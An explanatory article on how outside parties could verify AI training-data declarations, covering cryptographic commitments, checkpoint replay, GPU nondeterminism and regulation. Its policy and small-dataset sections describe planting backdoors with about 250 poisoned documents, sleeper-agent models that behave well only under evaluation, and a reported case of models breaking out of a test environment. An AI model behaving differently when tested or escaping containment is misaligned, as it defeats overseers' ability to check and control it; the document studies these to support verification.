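# Detecting undeclared training data in AI models without trusted firmware on every GPU

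## The problem of verifying what a model was trained on

Verifying training data means checking whether a developer's declaration of the data used to train an AI model is true and complete. The check is made by an outside party, such as a regulator, an auditor or a rival government. Completeness is harder to verify. A model is a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers which texts or images shaped them. The outside party therefore needs a record of the training and some reason to believe it.

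Researchers disagree about where that reason should come from. Some would use firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, to log what every AI chip does, and both sides would have to trust that firmware. Others want methods that work with ordinary GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train most large models) and rely on statistics, repeated computation, cryptography or monitoring of the data centre. Both approaches involve checking a training run, which is one small operation that the chips repeat thousands or millions of times.

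### One training step

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of adjustable numbers called weights. At each training step the computer takes a batch, a group of examples from the dataset, runs the network on it and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. It then computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Finally it moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write the step as

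$$g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i)), \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

where $X_i$ is the batch at step $i$, $W_i$ the weights before the step, $f$ the network, $L$ the loss, $g_i$ the gradient and $u$ the update rule. The rule may depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Adam, a popular optimizer (the part of the program that applies the update), keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set the size of each move. Those averages make up the optimizer state.

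Undeclared training data changes a model's weights. For example, suppose a network has a single weight of 0.50, and a training step subtracts one hundredth of the average gradient. Four declared examples have gradients of 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the weight falls to 0.48. If the developer secretly adds a fifth example with a gradient of 7, the average becomes 3 and the weight falls to 0.47. That difference of 0.01 is the only trace the fifth example leaves, and any other batch with an average gradient of 3 would also have produced 0.47.

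Training also involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. The computer draws both from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but that anyone with the same seed can reproduce.

During a long run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state at one moment. The training between two successive checkpoints is a segment. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring AI chips, points out that with an optimizer like Adam, a checkpoint should include the optimizer state as well as the weights, because a restart without it would produce a different next update. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, a system they tested on very small networks, also store the order of the batches. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud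 (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps. Each batch held 491,520 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so one segment covers about 490 million tokens.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A record is of little use if the developer can rewrite it after learning which part the outsider will inspect. Cryptography has a cheap remedy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the case of the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a dataset today and hand over the dataset next year, when anyone can hash it again and compare. The published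 hash is a commitment: it fixes the data without revealing them. (If an outsider could guess the contents, the developer adds a random string before hashing, so that nobody can test the guesses.)

A developer can commit to a thousand checkpoints at once with a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each checkpoint, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. To show later that a checkpoint belongs to the tree, the developer supplies the checkpoint and the neighbouring hash at each level, which for 1,024 checkpoints means ten hashes. The outsider can then recompute the path up to the root without seeing the other 1,023 checkpoints. In the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the scientist who trains the model posts one root after each pass through the data. The random numbers that select segments for inspection are generated only after that, so the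 scientist cannot prepare just those segments.

A commitment proves that a file has not changed since the developer published its hash, but not that the file was accurate to begin with. A developer can leave a dataset out of the record and commit to the incomplete version.

### Prover, verifier and covert adversary

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from cryptography. The prover trains a model and declares how it did so, and the verifier checks the declaration. The declaration is a training record, which most papers call a "training transcript". Shavit writes it as $\{M, D, W\}$, where $M$ is the settings of the run, including the seed, $D$ is the data in the order it was used, and $W$ is the checkpoints. The prover can give the verifier hashes of the record first and supply the contents later, on computers that both sides trust.

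Shavit assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, one that may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. An outright refusal to cooperate then counts as a sign of guilt, as it would in a financial audit. This assumption makes the verifier's task much easier, because the verifier doesn't have to catch every lie, only make detection likely enough to deter the prover. That threshold presumably varies, since a company facing criminal penalties might be deterred by a risk of detection that a government in an arms race would accept.

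### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues turned the verifier's goal into a formal definition, under the name Proof-of-Training-Data. An honest prover with dataset $D^*$ and settings $M^*$ follows an agreed procedure $\mathcal{P}$ and obtains

$$(W^*, J^*) = \mathcal{P}(D^*, M^*, c_1)$$

where $W^*$ is the final set of weights, $J^*$ is a witness (evidence about the run, in their scheme the series of checkpoints) and $c_1$ is noise that nobody can remove. The verifier applies a test $\mathcal{V}$ that returns 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject" and makes some random choices $c_2$ of its own. For an honest record the test must satisfy

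$$\Pr[\mathcal{V}(D^*, M^*, J^*, W^*, c_2) = 1] \geq 1 - \delta_1$$

Now let $\mathcal{A}$ be any cheating method that is computationally feasible. Given the true record and random choices $c_3$, it produces a false record $(D, M, J) = \mathcal{A}(D^*, M^*, J^*, W^*, c_3)$ with $D \neq D^*$. For every such method the test must satisfy

$$\Pr[\mathcal{V}(D, M, J, W^*, c_2) = 0] \geq 1 - \delta_2$$

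Both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must lie far below one half.

$\delta_1$ is the maximum rate of false alarms and $\delta_2$ the maximum rate of missed lies. If $\delta_1$ were 0.01, the verifier would wrongly reject at most one honest record in a hundred. If $\delta_2$ were 0.1, it would accept at most one dishonest record in ten. Nguyen and colleagues call the two conditions by their standard names, completeness and soundness, and note that a stricter test catches more dishonest records but also rejects more honest ones.

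No one can yet fully meet this definition. It covers provers who would use more computation to deceive the verifier than they used to train the model, whereas Proof-of-Learning, an older scheme for proving ownership of a model, had to withstand only cheats who wanted to use less. Choi and colleagues devise particular attacks and look for tests that defeat them, but do not claim to meet that standard. The definition also counts any difference between $D$ and $D^*$, down to a single example, and they concede that a test using far less computation than training will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. Shavit defined a closely related problem a little earlier, in which a record with false data counts as false only if the declared and true data differ by at least $\delta_3$ insertions and deletions. Shavit did not give a value for $\delta_3$. A scheme that works only for a very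 large $\delta_3$ would miss most of the undeclared datasets that a prover might want to hide.

Choi and colleagues distinguish four kinds of false record, which a prover can also combine:

- Data addition: the prover trains on the declared dataset and on further data that it does not declare.
- Data subtraction: the prover trains on only part of the declared dataset.
- Joined checkpoints ("glue-ing" in the paper): the prover reports two checkpoints as successive although no training led from one to the other.
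- A second dataset: the prover constructs a different dataset, with settings to match, that would also lead to the same final weights if someone ran the training.

### Why data addition is the hard case

If a prover declares data but doesn't train on all of it, the verifier still has the declared examples to test. Networks tend to do better on examples they have recently trained on, so the verifier can run the model on the declared examples and look for signs that some were left out of training. The verifier can't do this when the prover trains on extra, undeclared data, because Choi and colleagues note that it "does not know and cannot test" those points.

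The verifier has to show that the developer used no undeclared data, and evidence that the model learned the declared data cannot show this, however much of it there is. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make this objection to statistical methods, arguing that a model can show every sign of having learned the declared data in the declared order and still have learned something else during training. Marks that a data owner plants in a dataset, such as watermarks, have the same limitation. They can reveal that a developer used the dataset, but *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing outsourced training, rightly says that they do not by themselves show that the developer followed the declared process. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, treats ruling out other datasets as a separate task. In its example, a developer trains first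 on data it has scraped privately and then on the trust's data, so any test for the trust's data would come out positive.

Verification is easier when the verifier has a specific suspicion. Liu and Sharma's system answers queries about whether a trainer used a given sample, such as a question from an exam on which the model later scored well. But someone has to name the sample first, and an answer of "not used" is only as reliable as the record it is based on.

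A verifier who has no particular undeclared data in mind can still try to account for the whole change in the weights. If training on the declared data from one checkpoint leads exactly to the next, no part of the change is left for undeclared data to explain, unless the prover has constructed a second dataset that produces the same result. In the one-weight example, the declared batch leads to 0.48, but the prover reports 0.47. The difference of 0.01 exposes the addition, although the verifier doesn't know what the fifth example was. This approach depends on how small a difference the verifier can measure and how small a difference matters. Choi and colleagues' aims for a verifier include catching a prover who trained on some multiple of the declared amount of data and finding out whether a single data point was included.

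### Three separate claims

A developer's declaration that it trained a model on encyclopedias and licensed books may mean any of three things. The first is that the declared run is genuine, meaning that training on those texts with those settings took place and produced the model. The second is that the run used no other data. The third is that the developer carried out no other run, such as one that trained a second model on code for attacking computer networks. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

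Baker and colleagues separate most of these problems by dividing verification into subgoals. Subgoal 1.A is to check that declared uses of computing power are accurate, which means that the run is genuine and, read strictly, that nothing was added to it. Subgoal 1.B is to check that what the prover honestly declared also complies with the rules, for example that the data contain no prohibited biological sequences. Subgoal 2.A is to rule out undeclared large-scale work on known clusters of AI chips, and 2.B is to rule out hidden clusters. A verifier who wants to be sure that no other large run took place needs both 2.A and 2.B, and inspecting declared records can achieve neither. Shavit likewise notes that if companies volunteered hashed records of their large runs, this would not prove that they had trained no other models.

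Tools for the last claim have the opposite gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would hash all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, so that a prover could not secretly export the results of undeclared work. The verifier could later demand the data behind any hash. The device does not itself check that a declared computation gives the declared result, and the proposal does not cover hidden data centres.

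A prover could train on undeclared data, then declare a new run that starts from the resulting weights. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known pseudorandom generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can recompute them.

### Why not repeat the whole run?

The obvious way to check a declared training run is to repeat it from the beginning with the recorded data, settings and seed, then compare the final weights with the declared ones. An exact match would be strong evidence that the record is genuine and complete. Shavit and Choi et al. both consider this approach but reject it as a routine method.

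Repeating a training run to check what data it used takes as much computation as the original run. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government that repeated every run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The verifier would also need the prover's data, weights and settings, which companies and states guard closely. Training on GPUs is also not fully deterministic, so even an honest repeat ends at slightly different weights.

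A verifier can reduce the computation by replaying only the segments between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. The replay is still nondeterministic, so when it ends close to the declared checkpoint but not exactly on it, the verifier has to decide whether the difference comes from hardware noise or undeclared data.

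## Why regulators and treaty partners would check training data

How much undeclared data a verifier can tolerate missing depends on the rule it is enforcing. A few hidden documents hardly matter when the rule limits the total size of training runs, but they matter a great deal if the developer promised to leave out one person's medical records.

### Rules that depend on the training data

Nobody can tell from outside a data centre what kind of model the chips inside are training. Shavit points out that a model built for public benefit and one built for crime need the same hardware, and differ at most in code and data. He compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can make fuel for power stations or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, material for bombs. An inspector who monitored the training itself could learn much more. Shavit's list of checkable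 properties includes the total amount of computation, whether the training text contains code for exploiting security flaws, the share of steps that used reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results), and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. A rule could combine several of these. For example, it might require a developer to stop training before the model passed a set score if the developer had used more than a set amount of computation on reinforcement learning for writing code.

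The simplest data rule bans training on dangerous material or requires approval first. Either version gives a dishonest developer a reason to leave the material out of its declaration. Approval might also come with conditions, such as two that Shavit mentions, better protection against model theft and more access for auditors. A developer might hide data just to avoid these conditions.

Other rules would require developers to train on certain data. Shavit's example is fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model, to make it "helpful and harmless". This costs money, and a company may skip it if it fears that competitors will. A rule that everyone can check would remove that fear. A developer could break such a rule by declaring safety data that it never used. It could also use the data as declared and then remove its effect with undeclared training, which is data addition.

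Copyright and privacy duties concern individual works and people, so even a tiny amount of data can matter. An author whose novel went into a dataset of trillions of words still has a complaint about that novel.

States might also agree on limits with each other. Baker and colleagues list a limit on military models as one possibility. Negotiators could write it as a restriction on training with weapons data, though Baker and colleagues add that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military uses. A state that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals, so each would want evidence that the others are holding back too. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether they can be verified. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the European Union is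 still seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance, and that it backs a plan by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety.

Baker and colleagues place the detection of undeclared training data under Subgoal 1.A, which is to check that declarations are accurate. Subgoal 1.B, which is to check that the declared data and computation comply with the rules, depends on it. A scan for prohibited biological sequences will find nothing if the developer removed them from the files it handed over. Baker and colleagues treat a verification system as roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a rational cheater will choose the violation least likely to be detected. Better scanning of declared files would therefore achieve little while developers could still easily leave data out.

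The framework covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. According to a footnote, this may exclude some data rules. A rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data would be in scope, but a rule about 100% of it might not be, because a developer could break it with very little computation. Many of the rules above apply to 100% of the data, so they might be out of scope. Shavit's proposal also leaves out small-scale training.

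### Disclosure duties in force in 2026

Existing laws require developers to describe their training data, but governments mostly have to trust these descriptions. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Their duties under the act began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement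 began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

These powers would not easily expose a missing dataset. The company that wrote the summary also supplies the documents, and evaluating what the model can do gives poor evidence of everything it was trained on. The office's new whistleblower channel may be more useful, since an employee may know about data that the company's documents omit. The EU also depends on companies for news of serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

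Aguirre and Millet (2024) had already objected in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that documentation duties of this kind rest on trust in the developer, who could present a false or partial training set without being detected. They add that developers have many reasons besides dishonesty to under-report how much training went into a model, including competition and the experimental nature of the work. The EU's new powers raise the penalty for a false declaration but don't give officials a technical way to recognise one.

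Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out the topics, which include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator can't tell from a summary whether a particular drawing was in the data. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A company could omit an entire dataset from a summary like that without changing its wording.

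California's AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, but a state Assembly committee identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it. AB 2013 also exempts military and national security systems that only a federal body can use, which are probably the systems a rival country would most want to know about.

Even these summaries have met resistance. The AI company xAI sued to block the law, which *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls "modest on its face". In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The appeals court heard oral argument on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty remains in effect. xAI argues, among other things, that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. If companies object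 to a summary on those grounds, they will object far more strongly to any check that requires them to hand over the data itself.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026). Its central request is for the United States to support international work on "technical and governance tools" that could control the speed of automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). The request doesn't mention training data, but any agreement to hold back certain kinds of training would need more than self-reporting to establish what training took place.

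Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, followed in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One principle, as summarized in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is to place evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Depending on what they were allowed to see, such evaluators might compare a company's declaration with its internal records. That could work between a government and its domestic companies, but it's much harder to imagine the United States and China giving each other's inspectors the same access.

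### How much a small dataset can change

A verifier can't safely ignore small omissions, because even a small dataset can change how a model behaves. The best evidence concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many harmful documents it takes to plant a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each dataset that taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration with three seeds,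 for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, increased by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. Before these experiments, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to corrupt.

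The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. All 250 would fit into one of the 18,000 batches in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They trained a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of harmful examples from 0.1% to 5%, but this had little effect on success, which depended on how many the model had seen. They then fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. This backdoor is closer to what a safety regulator would worry about, and the number of examples again mattered more than the percentage.

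These results have limits. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers trained the Pythia model on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. They also studied an outsider who tampers with someone else's data. A developer hiding its own data would have more control, because it chooses the order of training and can test whether the backdoor still works before release. Most importantly, a backdoor changes when a model uses abilities it mostly already has. Teaching a model a new skill, such as advanced virology, presumably takes far more than 250 documents. A verifier worried only about new skills could therefore accept a less sensitive check than one worried about backdoors.

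Small datasets can also have effects that are hard to guess from their contents. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the change as broad but uneven, since some questions bring it out much more than others. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task, to see whether a model could learn it equally well with less misalignment elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also found that the model's internal activity in response to a test question, measured before fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The harm therefore seems to depend partly on the model, so an inspector who read only the fine-tuning data might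 see nothing alarming.

### Testing and computing limits as alternatives

That last finding is also a reason to doubt data rules altogether. If the same dataset can affect models differently, a list of forbidden material is an unreliable way to identify dangerous models. Code that exploits security flaws is useful for teaching a model to repair them, and a model that programs well enough may find such flaws without having seen exploit code. Baker and colleagues concede that technical rules may not fully capture policy goals such as preventing harmful capabilities. Shavit says that regulators should ultimately base thresholds on a model's capabilities, but noted in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict those from the scale of training.

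One alternative is to test the finished model, which measures the danger directly and doesn't require the developer to reveal its data. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes limiting the computing power used to train AI. The United States and China would lead an agreement banning training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some completed runs were already above the proposed limit, including that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took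 about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. They consider such limits practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. They admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. Because they expect better algorithms to get more capability out of the same computation, they would also restrict some AI research.

A computing limit suits Scher and colleagues' aim of preventing superintelligence, but it does little to reveal training on small datasets. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, the 420,000 harmful tokens would account for about $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, roughly one 300,000th of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. So a computing limit can't show whether someone has given a permitted model a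 hidden behaviour.

Souly and colleagues note that typical evaluations can also miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger and a tester is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. Aguirre and Millet describe two ways a developer can prepare a model for a test. The developer can train it on the test questions, or train it to behave well under evaluation and differently in use, which Anthropic researchers had shown to be possible with models they called "sleeper agents". Aguirre and Millet conclude that auditors need to know all the data that went into a model. Baker and colleagues add that testing a company's public products reveals nothing about systems it uses in private, and that a dishonest company might recognise the testers by their prompts or internet addresses and fake the answers. A test may also show that a model's safeguards are weak without showing whether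 they were always weak or whether someone removed them by fine-tuning.

Even a government that regulates only test results has a reason to check training data, since a good score means little if the developer trained on the answers. For copyright and privacy, testing can't replace checking the data, because the complaint is that the developer used the data at all. For safety, checking and testing work best together. Auditors could use a complete record of the training data to decide which behaviours to test for, though they would first have to find 250 harmful documents among hundreds of billions of tokens.

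## Why the same training run gives different weights on different GPUs

An honest replay usually ends at slightly different weights, mainly because the seed doesn't fix the order in which a GPU adds numbers. On a computer, that order can change the sum.

### Rounding

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fixed number of digits. A 32-bit number (FP32) holds about seven decimal digits, and a 16-bit number (FP16) holds about three. After each addition, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store.

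Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three FP16 numbers:

$$(65504 + (-65504)) + 1 = 1, \qquad 65504 + ((-65504) + 1) = 0$$

The first answer is correct. In the second sum, the bracket should come to −65,503, but FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped.

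Most rounding errors are far smaller than this, but later rounding can enlarge them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.1628 are added in FP32. Two different orders give sums about two millionths apart. The true sum lies almost halfway between two FP16 numbers, so converting the results to FP16 rounds one to 23.390625 and the other to 23.375, which makes the gap about 8,000 times as large. Developers often mix 16-bit and 32-bit numbers in training, so a long run includes a great many such conversions.

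### What changes the order of addition

A GPU is fast because it does thousands of small calculations at once. To add up a long list, it divides the list among groups of threads (parallel streams of instructions), and each group computes a partial sum. In one fast method, each group adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as that sum is ready. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that these updates, called atomic additions, happen in the order in which the threads arrive. Small delays, such as the time a thread waits for memory, can change that order from one run to the next.

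The software can also change how numbers are added. Developers rarely write their own kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. They use libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN, which contain several kernels for the same operation and select one while the model is running. *Mojo* (2026), a paper on software for financial AI, lists the input's shape, the batch size and the current state of the device among the things that affect the selection. Two runs of the same model may therefore use different kernels for the same layer. Upgrading cuDNN can also change the default kernel even if the developer's code stays the same, so a training record needs to include the library versions.

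With a fixed kernel and configuration, matrix multiplication usually gives the same result every time. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result varies only when the kernel splits a single sum across several blocks of threads, which large training runs rarely need. The main exception among a language model's operations is attention, which relates each token to other tokens in the text. When the GPU works backwards from the loss to compute gradients, part of each token's gradient is a sum over many other tokens, and different processors compute different pieces of that sum. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, combines the pieces with atomic additions by default. In *FoldAttention* (2026), such kernels repeated their results exactly on at most 8% of the many input shapes tested.

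Large runs also divide each batch among many GPUs, which then add their gradients together. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) names these sums and the backward pass of attention as two sources of variation that the seed doesn't control. It also compares two settings of DeepSpeed, a training library, that differ in how much of the model's state each GPU stores. Both settings do the same arithmetic but order and group the sums differently. A verifier who used eight GPUs to replay a segment that the prover ran on thousands would probably have to regroup the sums as well.

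The chip's own arithmetic is another source of differences. NVIDIA's GPUs multiply matrices in units called Tensor Cores. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) notes that the company's documentation describes their order of addition and their rounding as "unspecified". Researchers have had to infer the rules by feeding in chosen numbers and studying the results, as *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) did for eleven GPUs. Badash and colleagues report that, on a short calculation whose correct answer is 0.002, an A100 GPU gives 0.0020 and an L40S gives 0. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the L40S's generation of chips adds numbers in the same way as the A100's. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) also describes differences in Tensor Core arithmetic across four generations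 of NVIDIA hardware.

### One machine or two kinds of hardware

Thread timing can change a result between two runs on the same machine. A given chip's Tensor Cores round the same numbers the same way every time, so their rounding matters only when the prover and verifier use different GPU models.

A developer can remove the variation on one machine by fixing the kernels and the order of addition, though this makes training somewhat slower. *FoldAttention* reports three training runs of 2,000 steps that ended with bitwise identical weights. But this isn't enough when the verifier has a different kind of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three NVIDIA GPUs (an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti) with the same seed, the same software version and the library's deterministic settings switched on, and the results still diverged. GPU models differ in memory and in the number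 and size of their processors, so software divides the same sum differently on each model. They may also round differently.

A verifier therefore has to obtain the same model of GPU as the prover, imitate that GPU's arithmetic, or get the prover to record extra information about rounding during training. Choi and colleagues warn that obtaining the hardware may be infeasible if it is proprietary or very expensive.

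### How a difference in the last digit grows

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If one weight differs in its last digit, the network's outputs differ slightly, and so do the gradients of nearly all the other weights. The next step starts from a larger difference and adds new rounding errors.

Chang and colleagues measured this on language models with 1 billion weights. They started three runs from identical weights with the same seed, code and settings, two on one machine with eight H200 GPUs and the third on another machine with the same model of GPU. They measured the distance between two sets of weights as a fraction of the size of the weights. After one step the runs were 0.0000025 apart, and at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed. By step 100 the two runs on the same machine were 0.019 apart, more than 7,000 times as far. The run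 on the second machine was 0.020 away, so moving to another machine with the same GPUs added almost nothing. The loss, logged to four digits, didn't differ until somewhere between steps 7 and 26, so the loss curves didn't show the earliest differences in the weights.

Over a full training run, most of the resemblance disappears. Chang and colleagues repeated a public run of 69,369 steps from the same seed and ended at a distance of 1.34 from the original weights. Two public runs with different seeds were 1.42 apart, which is about the distance between two unrelated sets of weights of equal size. The repeat used different GPUs and software, but hardware noise alone probably accounts for most of the gap. When Chang and colleagues trained a model with 150 million weights twice on their own machines, the two runs were 1.12 apart after only 1,250 steps.

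Jia, Yaghini and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers (*Proof-of-Learning*, 2021). They divided the distance between a run and its repeat by the distance between two independently trained models, so a score of 1 means the repeat was no closer to the original than an unrelated model. Repeating all 78,000 steps gave 0.955 for a small network, ResNet-20, and 0.815 for the larger ResNet-50. Repeating single steps gave only 0.001 and 0.002. Deterministic settings lowered the full-run score to 0.569 for ResNet-20 but made no difference for ResNet-50, probably because those settings didn't cover its main source of randomness.

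Sensitivity also changes during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all hardware noise from the training of small image classifiers, then altered one copy of each network. Changing a single weight at the start sent the two copies to different solutions. The same change had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete, and halfway through, only very large changes still led to different solutions. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so a verifier can't predict it from a simple growth rate. More training doesn't always reduce sensitivity, as some language models were more sensitive during fine-tuning when they had been pretrained for longer.

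This favours replaying short segments. The verifier starts each replay from the declared checkpoint, so differences from earlier segments don't carry over. The *SciCheck* verifier relies on this, replaying only a few steps at a time and accepting small differences.

### Reproduction error

To judge a replay, the verifier needs to know how large the mismatch is compared with the training that took place. A gap of a given size means little if the weights moved a long way during the segment and a lot if they hardly moved. Reproduction error is the distance between the declared and replayed weights, divided by how far the weights moved in that segment. Choi and colleagues call segment $i$ reproducible if

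$$\Pr_{c}\left(\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|_2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\|_2 + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|_2\right)} < \epsilon\right) > 1 - \delta, \qquad \hat{W}_i = R(W_{i-1}, \Pi_i, c; M)$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the declared checkpoints at the start and end of the segment. $R$ stands for training on the declared sequence of data $\Pi_i$ with settings $M$ and hardware noise $c$, and $\hat{W}_i$ is the result of the replay. The double bars mean straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between weights. The fraction is the reproduction error, and its denominator is the average of the declared and replayed movements. The tolerance, $\epsilon$, is the largest error the verifier will accept, and $\delta$ limits how often an honest replay may exceed it.

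In the one-weight network, the weight starts at 0.50, the prover declares 0.47 and the replay gives 0.48. The reproduction error is the gap between the two results, 0.01, divided by the average of the two movements, 0.03 and 0.02, which gives 0.4. If the replay had given 0.4699, the error would have been about 0.003. Identical weights give an error of 0, and two equally long movements at right angles, which have nothing in common, give about 1.41.

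These figures are not comparable with those of Jia and colleagues, who divided by the distance between unrelated models. Choi and colleagues divided by the distance the weights move in one segment, which is usually much smaller, so the same gap looks larger. Their formula is better suited to the later part of training, when developers usually make the steps smaller and the weights move less.

### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

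Because honest replays differ, a mismatch alone doesn't prove that the prover cheated. The verifier also can't rely on comparing hashes, since weights that differ in one digit have unrelated hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, conclude that a hash can't be used to tell whether the stated procedure produced a model. This holds for ordinary training, where the verifier has to compare the weights themselves and decide how much difference to allow. It doesn't hold for all training, since *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced all 2,100 fine-tuning steps that it tested bit for bit.

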